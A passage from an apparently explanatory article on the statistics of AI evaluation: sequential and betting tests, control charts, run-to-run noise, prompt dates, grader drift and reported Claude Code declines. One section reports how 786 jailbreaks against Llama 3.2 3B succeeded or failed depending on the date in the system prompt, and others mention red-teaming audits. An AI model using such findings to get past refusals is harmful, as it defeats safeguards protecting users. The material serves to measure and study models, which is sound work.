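| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but an evaluation that runs to the end needs about 23% more trials than a single-look test with the same 80% power. With the O'Brien-Fleming limits it needs only about 3% more, but only a very large change in the error rate is likely to stop the evaluation at the first look. Pocock's limits seem better for a test of severe harm, where each extra day of exposure matters, and O'Brien-Fleming for a routine benchmark.

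### Tests that allow any number of looks

*Always-valid tests* let the evaluator check after every trial and stop at any time. One such test works as a series of bets. Suppose both versions get the same prompts, and the evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each flip (a prompt that only one version fails), they stake half their wealth on it being a new failure. A new failure multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and a fixed prompt multiplies it by 0.5. If the update changed nothing, new failures and fixes are equally likely, so the bet is fair, with an average multiplier of 1.

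The evaluator declares a rise if the wealth ever reaches 20. In a fair game that starts at 1, the chance of this is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler could profit on average by stopping at 20. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds however often the evaluator checks the wealth. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is 1/α.

With 14 new failures and 4 fixed prompts, the wealth is 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁴ = 18.2, just short of 20. The one-sided McNemar test gives these flips a p-value of 0.015, so a test that allows stopping at any time needs more evidence to detect a change. But if the last flip was a fixed prompt, the wealth was 36.5 just before it, and the evaluator would already have raised the alarm. The evaluator can vary the stake, provided they choose it before seeing the next flip. A poor choice makes the test slower to detect a change but doesn't add false alarms.

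Researchers have begun to use such bets in AI evaluations. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives each prompt to a baseline model and its current version, scores both replies for a behaviour such as toxicity, and trains a small neural network to bet on the difference. The test can tolerate small changes by dividing each payout by a number slightly above 1, so the wealth grows only if the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance.

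*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose their next prompts based on earlier replies. *Red-teaming*, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour, usually works this way. An ordinary p-value would be invalid because the auditor doesn't fix the prompts or the stopping point in advance.

The same idea works for intervals. A *confidence sequence* gives a new interval after each trial, and the 95% guarantee applies to all the intervals at once, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the latest one is narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with predictions from earlier models' results, which help choose the next questions. This could save money on benchmarks with thousands of questions.

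### Control charts for models in use

After a model's release, an evaluator may want to monitor its error rate indefinitely. A simple betting test can then be slow to detect a change, because months of unsuccessful bets may already have reduced the wealth almost to nothing. *Control charts*, which factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, avoid this by discarding old results that show no sign of a problem.

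The *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) dates from 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives its formula as:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Xᵢ is the latest result, μ₀ is the normal level and K is an allowance for small deviations. The total U starts at zero and can't fall below it. The chart signals a change when U exceeds a limit H.

For runs of 400 trials with a normal level of 12 unsafe replies, the standard deviation from sampling noise is about 3.4. A common choice is to set K at half a standard deviation, 1.7, and H at five standard deviations, 17. A run with 22 unsafe replies then adds 22 − 12 − 1.7 = 8.3 to the total, and three such runs in a row trigger the alarm. If the counts follow a bell curve, a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 930 runs on average and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about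 ten runs. Unlike a betting test, which limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, a CUSUM chart limits how often they occur.

These figures depend on accurate estimates of the normal level and the noise. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned monitoring rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A simpler threshold rule on another measure detected 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In the original conversations, reasoning began to decline at the first turn, so there was no normal period to set a baseline from.

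Li compared a betting test with a Page-Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, for detecting when an AI grader had changed. The detector stayed within its false-alarm limit, but when a real change made the grader more lenient, it detected the change only 8% of the time. Unlike the betting test, it also needed separate streams without drift to set its threshold. The betting test detected a change of grader version in all 60 runs. However, Li designed the betting test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

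Even a well-chosen baseline can go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users, documents, tools and refusal policies can all change after release, and that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that learn or adapt. Updating the baseline with recent results is also risky, because small rises in the error rate could again build up unnoticed.

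### Did Claude Code get worse in January 2026?

MarginLab runs a daily test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it has no affiliation with any developer of leading models. In January 2026, MarginLab gave Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day and reported that the share it solved had fallen from 58% to 54% over 655 trials. In an online discussion copied by the site frontpage, a commenter called this drop statistically significant.

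Whether it was significant depends on how the test treats the baseline. If the 58% is exactly known, only the later result is uncertain:

z = (0.58 − 0.54)/√(0.58 × 0.42/655) = 2.07

This gives a p-value of 0.04. But if the 58% came from another 655 trials, it has its own sampling noise. The ordinary two-proportion test then applies, with a pooled rate of 56%:

z = (0.58 − 0.54)/√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/655 + 1/655)) = 1.46

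The p-value is now 0.14, so the fall is not significant. If the baseline came from a single day of 50 tasks, z would be only 0.55.

Treating the baseline as exact is correct when it is a target, such as a failure rate written into a contract. When it is an estimate from a run as large as the later one, treating it as exact raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 17%. The baseline would need about ten times as many trials as the later run to bring that rate down to 6%. If the baseline period had unusually few failures by chance, every later day will look worse than it should, and a month of apparent declines may all come from that one chance result. Choosing an unusually good week as the baseline almost guarantees this.

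MarginLab seems to have kept this approach for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker required a change of 13.8 points for significance with 50 trials, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. These thresholds are close to or slightly below those for a baseline that is known exactly. If the baseline had as many trials as the run being tested, they should be about 19.5, 7.4 and 3.7 points. The tracker also tests daily, weekly and monthly results, which increases the chance of a false alarm.

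In the January discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, the programming benchmark on which SWE-Bench-Pro builds, objected that much of the movement could come from using only 50 tasks and running them once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks 5 or 10 times a day and averaging the results, which would take 1,500 to 3,000 trials a day, 30 to 60 times the current number. That is expensive, but detecting a real fall from 58% to 54% with 80% power takes about 2,400 independent trials before the change and another 2,400 after it. At 50 trials a day, collecting them would take 48 days before the change and 48 days after it.

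Because the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, its 655 trials are weaker evidence about programming in general than 655 trials on different tasks would be. For these 50 tasks alone, the z-test may overestimate the noise, because it includes differences in difficulty between tasks, which are the same before and after. If the chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, removing those differences would raise z from 1.46 to about 1.8, still below 1.96. If success varied more between tasks, z could pass 1.96. MarginLab could check this by comparing the results task by task.

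A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team wrote in the discussion that a faulty change to the software around the model went in on 26 January and the team rolled it back on 28 January. At most three daily runs, or 150 trials, could have included the fault. To explain the whole 4-point fall, the fault would have had to lower the success rate on those days by about 17 points. A smaller effect could explain part of the fall, but it would be indistinguishable from noise in the monthly figure. The tracker always uses the latest version of Claude Code, so even a clear fall in its results could come from the software rather than the model.

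## How far does a score move when the same model is run again?

MarginLab's daily scores would have moved even if Anthropic had changed nothing. An evaluator needs to know how far an unchanged model's score moves to work out how much of a gap between two runs comes from a change in the model. They can measure this with a *repeat run*, a second run of the same model under conditions as similar as possible.

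### Why an unchanged model gives different replies

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each chosen token affects the probabilities for later ones, so one different word early in a reply can change everything after it. An evaluator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, has a similar effect.

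Replies can still differ because of rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many models use, has no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a small difference can change which one has the higher probability. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which rounding changes the next word of a sentence from "eggs" to "butter".

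The order of the additions depends on the type and number of chips, the software, and the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who consider changes in batch size the main reason hosted models give different replies at temperature zero. Batch size varies with traffic, so other users' requests can affect an evaluation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request joins. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls the random choice of tokens.

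Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can avoid most of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that computing with 32-bit numbers largely removes the problem, and some specialised software gives identical replies however requests are batched, with some loss of speed. People who test a model through a company's service usually have neither option. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different replies over time, and supplies an identifier that helps users notice when its serving system has changed.

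### Four repeat runs of one model

Besides testing compressed models, Kübler and colleagues made four runs that in theory should have matched their baseline exactly. The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, run on eight H100 chips with the same 25,282 questions as their other tests.

| What changed | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 points |
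| Another serving program | 2.76% | +0.08 points |
| One chip instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 points |
| An older type of chip (A100) | 2.73% | +0.14 points |

None of the four runs showed a significant loss of accuracy. All of them scored slightly higher than the baseline, but they were compared with the same first run, which could have scored slightly low by chance.

The small changes in accuracy are what coin tosses would produce. On the older chip, about 690 answers flipped. If a coin had decided the direction of each flip, the net change would have a standard deviation of √690, or about 26 answers, which is 0.10 points. The observed change was 1.4 times that standard deviation. At the same flip rate, a test of 400 questions would have about 11 flips and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

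Choosing tokens at random causes many more flips than rounding does. Kübler and colleagues did ten runs at a temperature of 0.3 to find questions that never flip, and about 20% of the answers flipped each time. If the flips were equally likely to go either way, the score on those 12,032 questions would typically move by only about 0.4 points.

### A date that nobody chose

The conditions of a run can change even when the evaluator keeps every setting the same. Many open models come with a *chat template*, code that combines the user's message with a *system prompt* (background instructions that the model reads first). Some templates put the current date in the system prompt, so the same evaluation sends the model different text on different days.

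In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks covering exam questions, school mathematics, instruction-following and programming. They used 96 items from each benchmark, a temperature of zero and nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every reply exactly, so any difference between runs with different dates came from the date. Kübler and colleagues didn't get exact repeats, probably because their server grouped requests as they arrived, whereas Zahran and colleagues kept the batches fixed.

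Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of items flipped, and accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of items, about as many as changing the batch size from 32 to 8 (4.2%).

The directions of these flips also look roughly random. With 96 items, a flip rate of 6.6% means about six flips. If their directions were random, the average gap between two runs would be about 2 points, close to what the researchers found. For one model on the programming test, 20.5% of the items flipped and the score moved by 3.5 points on average, compared with the 3.7 expected from random directions. On a benchmark of 10,000 items with a 6.6% flip rate, the average gap would be only about 0.2 points.

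However, 96 items are too few to show that the flips cancel completely. At the median flip rate, the standard error of the difference between two dates is about 2.6 points, so a date that lowered accuracy by 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

Evaluators rarely control or record the date inserted into the prompt. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixed this date by default. Only four could save the full text sent to the model. They also checked 16 conference papers that had used models whose templates insert the current date. Ten reported the temperature or said they always took the most likely token, but none reported the date. Some templates don't look up the current date. Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the serving software supplies another date.

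### When the flips don't cancel

Random flips in both directions act like sampling noise, so their effect on the score shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts. If 20% of prompts flip at random, the score typically moves by 2.2 points with 400 prompts and by 0.22 points with 40,000. But some changes in conditions shift many prompts in the same direction. If the conditions of the second run raise the rate of unsafe replies by 2 points, the score will rise by about 2 points with either number of prompts. With more prompts, the rise is only more likely to be significant in McNemar's test or any other test, and the evaluator may then blame the model.

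Zahran and colleagues found an extreme case by searching for dates in any year that hurt accuracy. When the system prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, Llama 3.1 8B got 36 exam questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only one right that it had previously got wrong. Its accuracy fell by 36.5 points, mostly because it refused to answer, often after questioning the date. Nobody is likely to use that date, but a lopsided split like 36 to 1 is typical of a shared shift.

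The evidence for large shared shifts in accuracy between realistic dates is weaker. The largest loss among 144 comparisons was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on the instruction-following test, where 22 items went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The number of replies that never reached a final answer rose from 28 to 42. The p-value for the drop in accuracy was 0.050, but with 144 comparisons, a drop this large could be chance.

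Faults in the service that runs a model can also shift many results together. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models each attacked the same practice computer system 100 times. The experiment's software logged 91 refusals by Claude and none by the other models, but all 91 were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. After one such error, the next request failed in the same way 88% of the time. Once the service had recovered, four more attempts ran without any overload errors. The log made Claude look more cautious than the other models, and running more trials during the overload would have made the evidence for that look stronger.

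### Do jailbreaks depend on the day?

Zahran and colleagues also tested 786 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, on Llama 3.2 3B. All of them had succeeded with the date set to 26 April 2026. Under each of eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% failed. More than half failed under at least one of these dates, but only 2.5% failed under all eight.

The success rate could only fall because of how the researchers selected these prompts. They took them from a stored set of attacks on the same model and kept those that an automated grader had scored above 0.6, where 0.5 counts as a success. The set therefore contained no prompts that failed on 26 April but might have worked on another day. Suppose there are 2,000 jailbreaks and each works on a random half of all dates. If someone keeps the 1,000 that work today, only about 500 of those will work tomorrow. The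 success rate will seem to have halved, although about 1,000 of the original 2,000 will work on either day. The experiment shows that whether a jailbreak works can depend on the date, but it can't show that a different date makes the model safer.

The same mistake can make an update look like an improvement. An evaluator in the running example might retest only the 12 prompts that drew unsafe replies in the first run. They would probably get fewer than 12 unsafe replies the second time, even if the update had changed nothing.

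Selection alone doesn't explain why the success rate varied so much between the other dates. It was 67.9% under one date and 84.9% under another, a gap of about 134 prompts. At most 371 prompts can have flipped between those two dates, and if each flip were independent and equally likely to go either way, the gap would rarely exceed 38. Changing the date must have moved many prompts in the same direction. This makes sense because the prompts come from six families of attack, and those in a family resemble each other. The success rate of one family, DeepInception, ranged from 58% to 93% across plausible dates.

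There was much less movement on prompts that the researchers hadn't selected by outcome. They gave all six models 100 harmless requests that look harmful and 100 harmful ones. No plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate for either kind, although a test with 100 prompts of each kind could miss small changes. For the two models that write out their reasoning before answering, 10% to 14% of outcomes differed between plausible dates. But 8% to 9% changed when the researchers kept the same date and shuffled the order of the prompts, so most of the variation between dates was probably ordinary noise.

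In another experiment, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers that the same model had given to the same instruction under different plausible dates. It graded each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer both times. When the answers differed, it chose a winner 61% to 73% of the time, depending on which model had written them. An evaluator who asks an AI grader to compare the old and new versions of a model should therefore expect many wins even if the versions are identical. The wins are evidence of a change only if they favour one version more often than chance would.

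### Larger models and agents

These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and there is some evidence that larger models change their answers less often. Kübler and colleagues applied the same 8-bit compression to two Llama models. It flipped 7.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and 3.2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's, though the larger model was tested on only five of the six benchmarks. In the date study, the fewest flips, 2.7%, came from the largest model, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

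Size isn't the only factor, though. Two models in the date study reason before they answer: gpt-oss-20B, the second largest, which flipped 9.5% of the items, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, which flipped 15.9%. A long chain of reasoning gives a small difference more opportunities to grow. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models' accuracy differed by up to 9% after changes that should have had no effect. Leading models now also reason at length, so their size may not make them stable.

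*Agents*, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, have even more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two kinds of agent software, each at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The largest model, Devstral 2, which has 123 billion parameters and ran through its developer's online service, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% with one kind of software.

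Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between runs. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's advice against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then tried a different solution in each.

Most of this variation seems to come from individual tasks varying independently rather than from shifts that affect a whole run. The scores of an agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on average had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. In five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time and 52.9% at least once. If tasks vary independently, a beta distribution of success rates fitted to those figures gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so shared shifts would explain little of the variation.

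This check is rough, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. Wang also warns that the spread of a few total scores is an unreliable measure of noise, and shows that results for each question give a better one. But that estimate assumes no shift shared across questions, so comparing the two is useful. Even then, repeat runs made close together can't show the effect of a later server change. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, notes that a company can alter a model or the system that runs it without changing the model's name.

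For an evaluator who wants to compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks, the standard deviation between runs gives the number of runs needed. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes:

runs of each agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5²/2² = 8.8

This agrees with Bjarnason and colleagues' own estimate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates about 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. The calculation assumes that each run deviates independently. If the server performs badly during all of one agent's runs, averaging them won't remove the effect on its score.

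Other tests of agents similarly show results on individual tasks changing between runs while the total stays fairly stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 programming scenarios. Sixteen of them passed in some runs and failed in others, yet the overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94. That score also gives credit for the quality of the work. A simple pass rate would probably have varied more. If each of those 16 scenarios had an even chance of passing, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

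*ORAgentBench* (2026) compared three runs of a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found a standard deviation of 6.5 points in the pass rate on easy tasks and smaller deviations on its other measures. These figures may understate the variation, because the researchers picked one of the three runs for its similarity to their main results. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation in tasks that involve several applications, where an agent has more early decisions to make.

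### How stable are refusals?

Safety evaluators need to know whether refusals vary as much between runs as answers to test questions do. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times per model at each of four temperatures. An AI grader marked each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

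Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts received more than one label across their five replies at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. These figures overstate how often a label changes between two single runs, because a prompt counts if even one of its five replies gets a different label. For two runs, the share would be 40% to 80% as large. The grader caused some of the variation. For one model at temperature 0, Larsen traced at least 9 of 81 changes to the grader alone.

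Few published studies seem to repeat their measurements of refusals by the largest current models. The attacks on the practice computer system provide a small piece of evidence: none of the four models refused in any of the 400 attempts, setting aside server errors. But all those attempts used the same task, and a model that never refuses one task may still be inconsistent on others.

The instability Larsen found varied widely by type of request. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while results for the 15 prompts about self-harm hardly varied. With the same model and settings, a set of clearly dangerous requests may therefore get nearly the same score every time, while the score for a set of borderline requests may change a lot. Evaluators can't safely rely on a flip rate from someone else's benchmark, and should repeat runs with their own prompts.

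## What besides the model can shift the measured rate?

Repeat runs hold conditions as steady as possible, but the runs before and after an update may be weeks or months apart. In that time, people may rewrite prompts, replace the grader, change a default setting or move the work to other machines. Each of these can change the measured error rate even if the model hasn't changed. Because such changes affect a whole run at once, adding trials doesn't reduce the resulting *between-run variation*.

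### Different prompts

On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench tests, posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or secretly weakened. When BridgeMind retested how often the model makes things up, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.3% and its rank from second to tenth. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026) reports that an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, then pointed out that the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%.

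The new tasks could account for the whole fall. If accuracy on the six shared tasks stayed at 83.3% and all tasks count equally, an average of about 65% on the other 24 would bring the total down to 68.3%. The runs were also small, and even if all the tasks were random draws from one pool, the z-test would give a p-value of about 0.46. That figure is rough because 68.3% of 30 is 20.5, so some tasks seem to earn partial credit. A 13-point drop on one task would produce the 2.2-point fall on the shared tasks. Calcraft blamed most of that fall on a single fabrication, and BridgeMind hadn't repeated the tasks to see how often the model would make the same mistake.

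The four percentages look inconsistent. The first run contained only the six shared tasks, so its overall result should equal its result on those tasks, but the overall result is 83.3% and the other is 87.6%. The two figures probably measure different things. In the posts quoted in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026), BridgeMind wrote of "accuracy" and Calcraft of a "score", and neither defined the term. *BridgeBench Shows Top AI Models at 10% Accuracy Despite Strong Reasoning* (Moho Amer, 2026) reports that BridgeBench's separate reasoning test gives each model three measures, one of which is accuracy. If the hallucination test is similar, the 87.6% and 85.4% can be compared with each other but not with the headline figures.

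A large run can have the same problem if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 1% of ordinary prompts and 21% of borderline ones. A set of 400 prompts with 40 borderline ones should produce 12 unsafe replies, and a set of 400 with 90 borderline ones should produce 22. These are the counts in the running example, but here the model hasn't changed. Even when the list of prompts is fixed, the model's input may change, since a chat template can insert a new date.

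### Retesting only the failures

Retesting only the prompts that failed in the first run can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't changed. If 100 prompts each fail half the time, about 50 fail in the first run, and only about 25 of those fail again in the second, even without an update. Testing only the jailbreaks that worked on one date biases a comparison in the same way.

This is *regression to the mean*. Results that someone picks for being extreme usually owe part of that to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The size of the effect depends on how consistently each prompt fails. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the expected number of first failures is the sum of the pᵢ, and the expected number of prompts that fail twice is the sum of their squares:

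share of failures that fail again ≈ Σpᵢ²/Σpᵢ

Retesting only the prompts that failed in the first run can lower the measured failure rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose 12 of 400 prompts got unsafe replies in the first run. If those 12 prompts always fail, all 12 will fail again. If 24 prompts each fail half the time, about 6 of the 12 will fail again. If all 400 prompts have a 3% chance of failing, fewer than one of the 12 will fail again on average. So a retest of the 12 failures can't show that an update helped unless the evaluator also knows how often the old model repeats its own failures.

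Choosing prompts that the old model handled well creates the opposite bias. Developers often keep a list of such prompts to check that an update hasn't broken anything, and the number of failures on that list can only go up. In the example with 100 prompts, rerunning the old model itself on the 50 it passed would produce about 25 "new" failures.

Whole runs also regress toward the mean. If the underlying rate stays at 4.25%, the run after one with 22 unsafe replies will have 17 on average. A developer who rewrites the system prompt after seeing 22 unsafe replies will probably see an improvement, even if the new wording has no effect.

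### A grader that marks differently

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe replies that it marks as unsafe, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as unsafe. If p is the true rate of unsafe replies, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The table applies this to a model whose true rate is always 3%.

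| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate | Expected count in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3.7% | 14.7 |
| 90% | 3% | 5.6% | 22.4 |
| 60% | 1% | 2.8% | 11.1 |
| 60% | 3% | 4.7% | 18.8 |

If the false-positive rate rises by two points, the observed rate rises from 3.7% to 5.6%, nearly as large an increase as in the running example. Sensitivity matters much less when errors are rare. At a true rate of 3%, 97% of replies are safe, so each additional point in the false-positive rate adds 0.97 points to the observed rate, while each additional point of sensitivity adds only 0.03.

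No test in the earlier sections protects against this. With 4,000 trials per run, the shift from 3.7% to 5.6% would typically give a p-value of about 0.00004, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Using the same prompts in both runs doesn't help, because the stricter grader pushes most of the flips in one direction. The shift is also hard to detect by checking the grader's work. For an 80% chance of telling a 1% false-positive rate from a 3% one, a person would have to check about 760 safe replies for each version of the grader.

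If both kinds of mistake stay the same, the grader can hide part of a change but can't create one. Subtracting the formula for one run from the formula for the other gives:

observed change = true change × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a grader catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct responses, a true rise of 2.5 points appears as 2.2 points. But using the same grader in both runs doesn't guarantee that these rates stay the same. If an update makes the model add more warnings, or describe a danger before declining to help, a grader that was accurate on the old style may misjudge the new one, which changes the false-positive rate.

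Changes in how answers are checked can shift published scores. In a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Using an improved checking process, the company had found three more answers that the model reached in an unintended way, and it marked them wrong without rerunning the test. The correction is small, but Anthropic applied it only to the best-scoring single-agent setup, so comparisons between that setup and the others now use scores from two different checks.

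### Human judges who become stricter

Human graders can change how they judge answers without anyone intending it. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only votes in which both models were fixed versions. They compared each pair of models only with itself over time.

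The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the average share was 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. At 1.71 points a month, two runs six months apart would differ by about 10 points even if the models had not changed.

A change in who votes can't explain all of this. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 (with a standard error of 0.68, because such votes are few). Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter on their first vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models had raised everyone's expectations. The timing fits, but the models on the site improved so steadily that their effect can't be separated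 from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

Harder prompts are the main rival explanation. The rise falls only to 1.57 points a month after controlling for language, topic, difficulty and length, and it is still 1.30 on easy English prompts. But the public data contain no text, so the difficulty labels may miss ways that requests became more demanding. A fixed set of prompts and saved replies would test this explanation better. The voters also had no written standard for "bad", and graders who follow detailed criteria would probably drift less.

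Choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change on average, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share did fall during 2023, when there were few votes. The models also shared most of the drift. Seventeen of 18 fixed models seemed to get significantly worse. The average decline for all 18 was 1.40 points a month, but it fell to 0.19 after the researchers subtracted, for each model, the monthly movement in pairs that didn't include it.

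The standard errors in this study illustrate between-run variation. The standard error of the main trend was 0.07 points when the researchers allowed votes on the same pair of models to be related, and 0.18 when they also allowed for events that affect all votes in a given week. Having more than a million votes doesn't remove this variation, because if everyone votes more harshly one week, all of that week's votes shift together.

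### Changes in the product around the model

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. They were right about the product, but Anthropic's explanation leaves the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the surrounding software:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
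| 4 March to 7 April | The default amount of reasoning went from high to medium | Faster replies that users found less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | Worse programming, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

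According to Anthropic, none of this affected the API, the connection through which other software uses the same models. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API during those weeks should have found no change, while one who tested it through Claude Code might have found a decline. Both could have been right, because the second evaluator would have measured the model together with the product that most programmers were using, rather than the model alone.

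The company's own evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems. A typical benchmark can miss the idle-session bug because it gives an agent a task and lets it work straight through, so no session sits idle for the hour it takes to trigger the bug. The line about length passed several weeks of tests. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did.

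MarginLab's daily tracker would have had little chance of detecting the effect of that line. It could have run at most 250 trials while the line was in force, but detecting a drop of 3 percentage points from 58% with 80% power takes about 4,300 trials before the change and as many after it.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which gives it an interest in blaming settings for the decline. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies the suspicion. Outsiders can't check most of its account, but Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the model's reasoning had become much shallower from February on, which is before any of the three changes.

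VentureBeat reports two replies from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. He said that one change in her data only hid the reasoning from users and didn't shorten it, and that on 9 February Opus 4.6 had begun adjusting how much reasoning it did. If he is right about the display, part of the apparent decline came from the measuring method, much as with a new grader. But Okoth cites another figure from an analysis of over 6,800 sessions, probably the same analysis, in which the ratio of files read to edits made fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Hiding text wouldn't cause that, so either Claude Code was working differently or people were giving it different tasks.

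Similar complaints in August 2025 also had causes outside the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to three infrastructure bugs that made some replies worse. At first, the company couldn't distinguish the bugs' effects from ordinary variation in feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which apparent declines in a model often turn out to come from its tools or infrastructure. But sometimes the model itself has changed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found real differences between the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT.

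### Memory limits

An agent that writes and runs programs can fail a task because it runs out of memory or processing power, so its score depends partly on the evaluator's computer. The computer has little effect when a model only answers questions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks that each come with a recommended allowance of memory and processing power. The model attempted the tasks under six allowances, from a strict limit at the recommended level to no limit. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit (p < 0.01).

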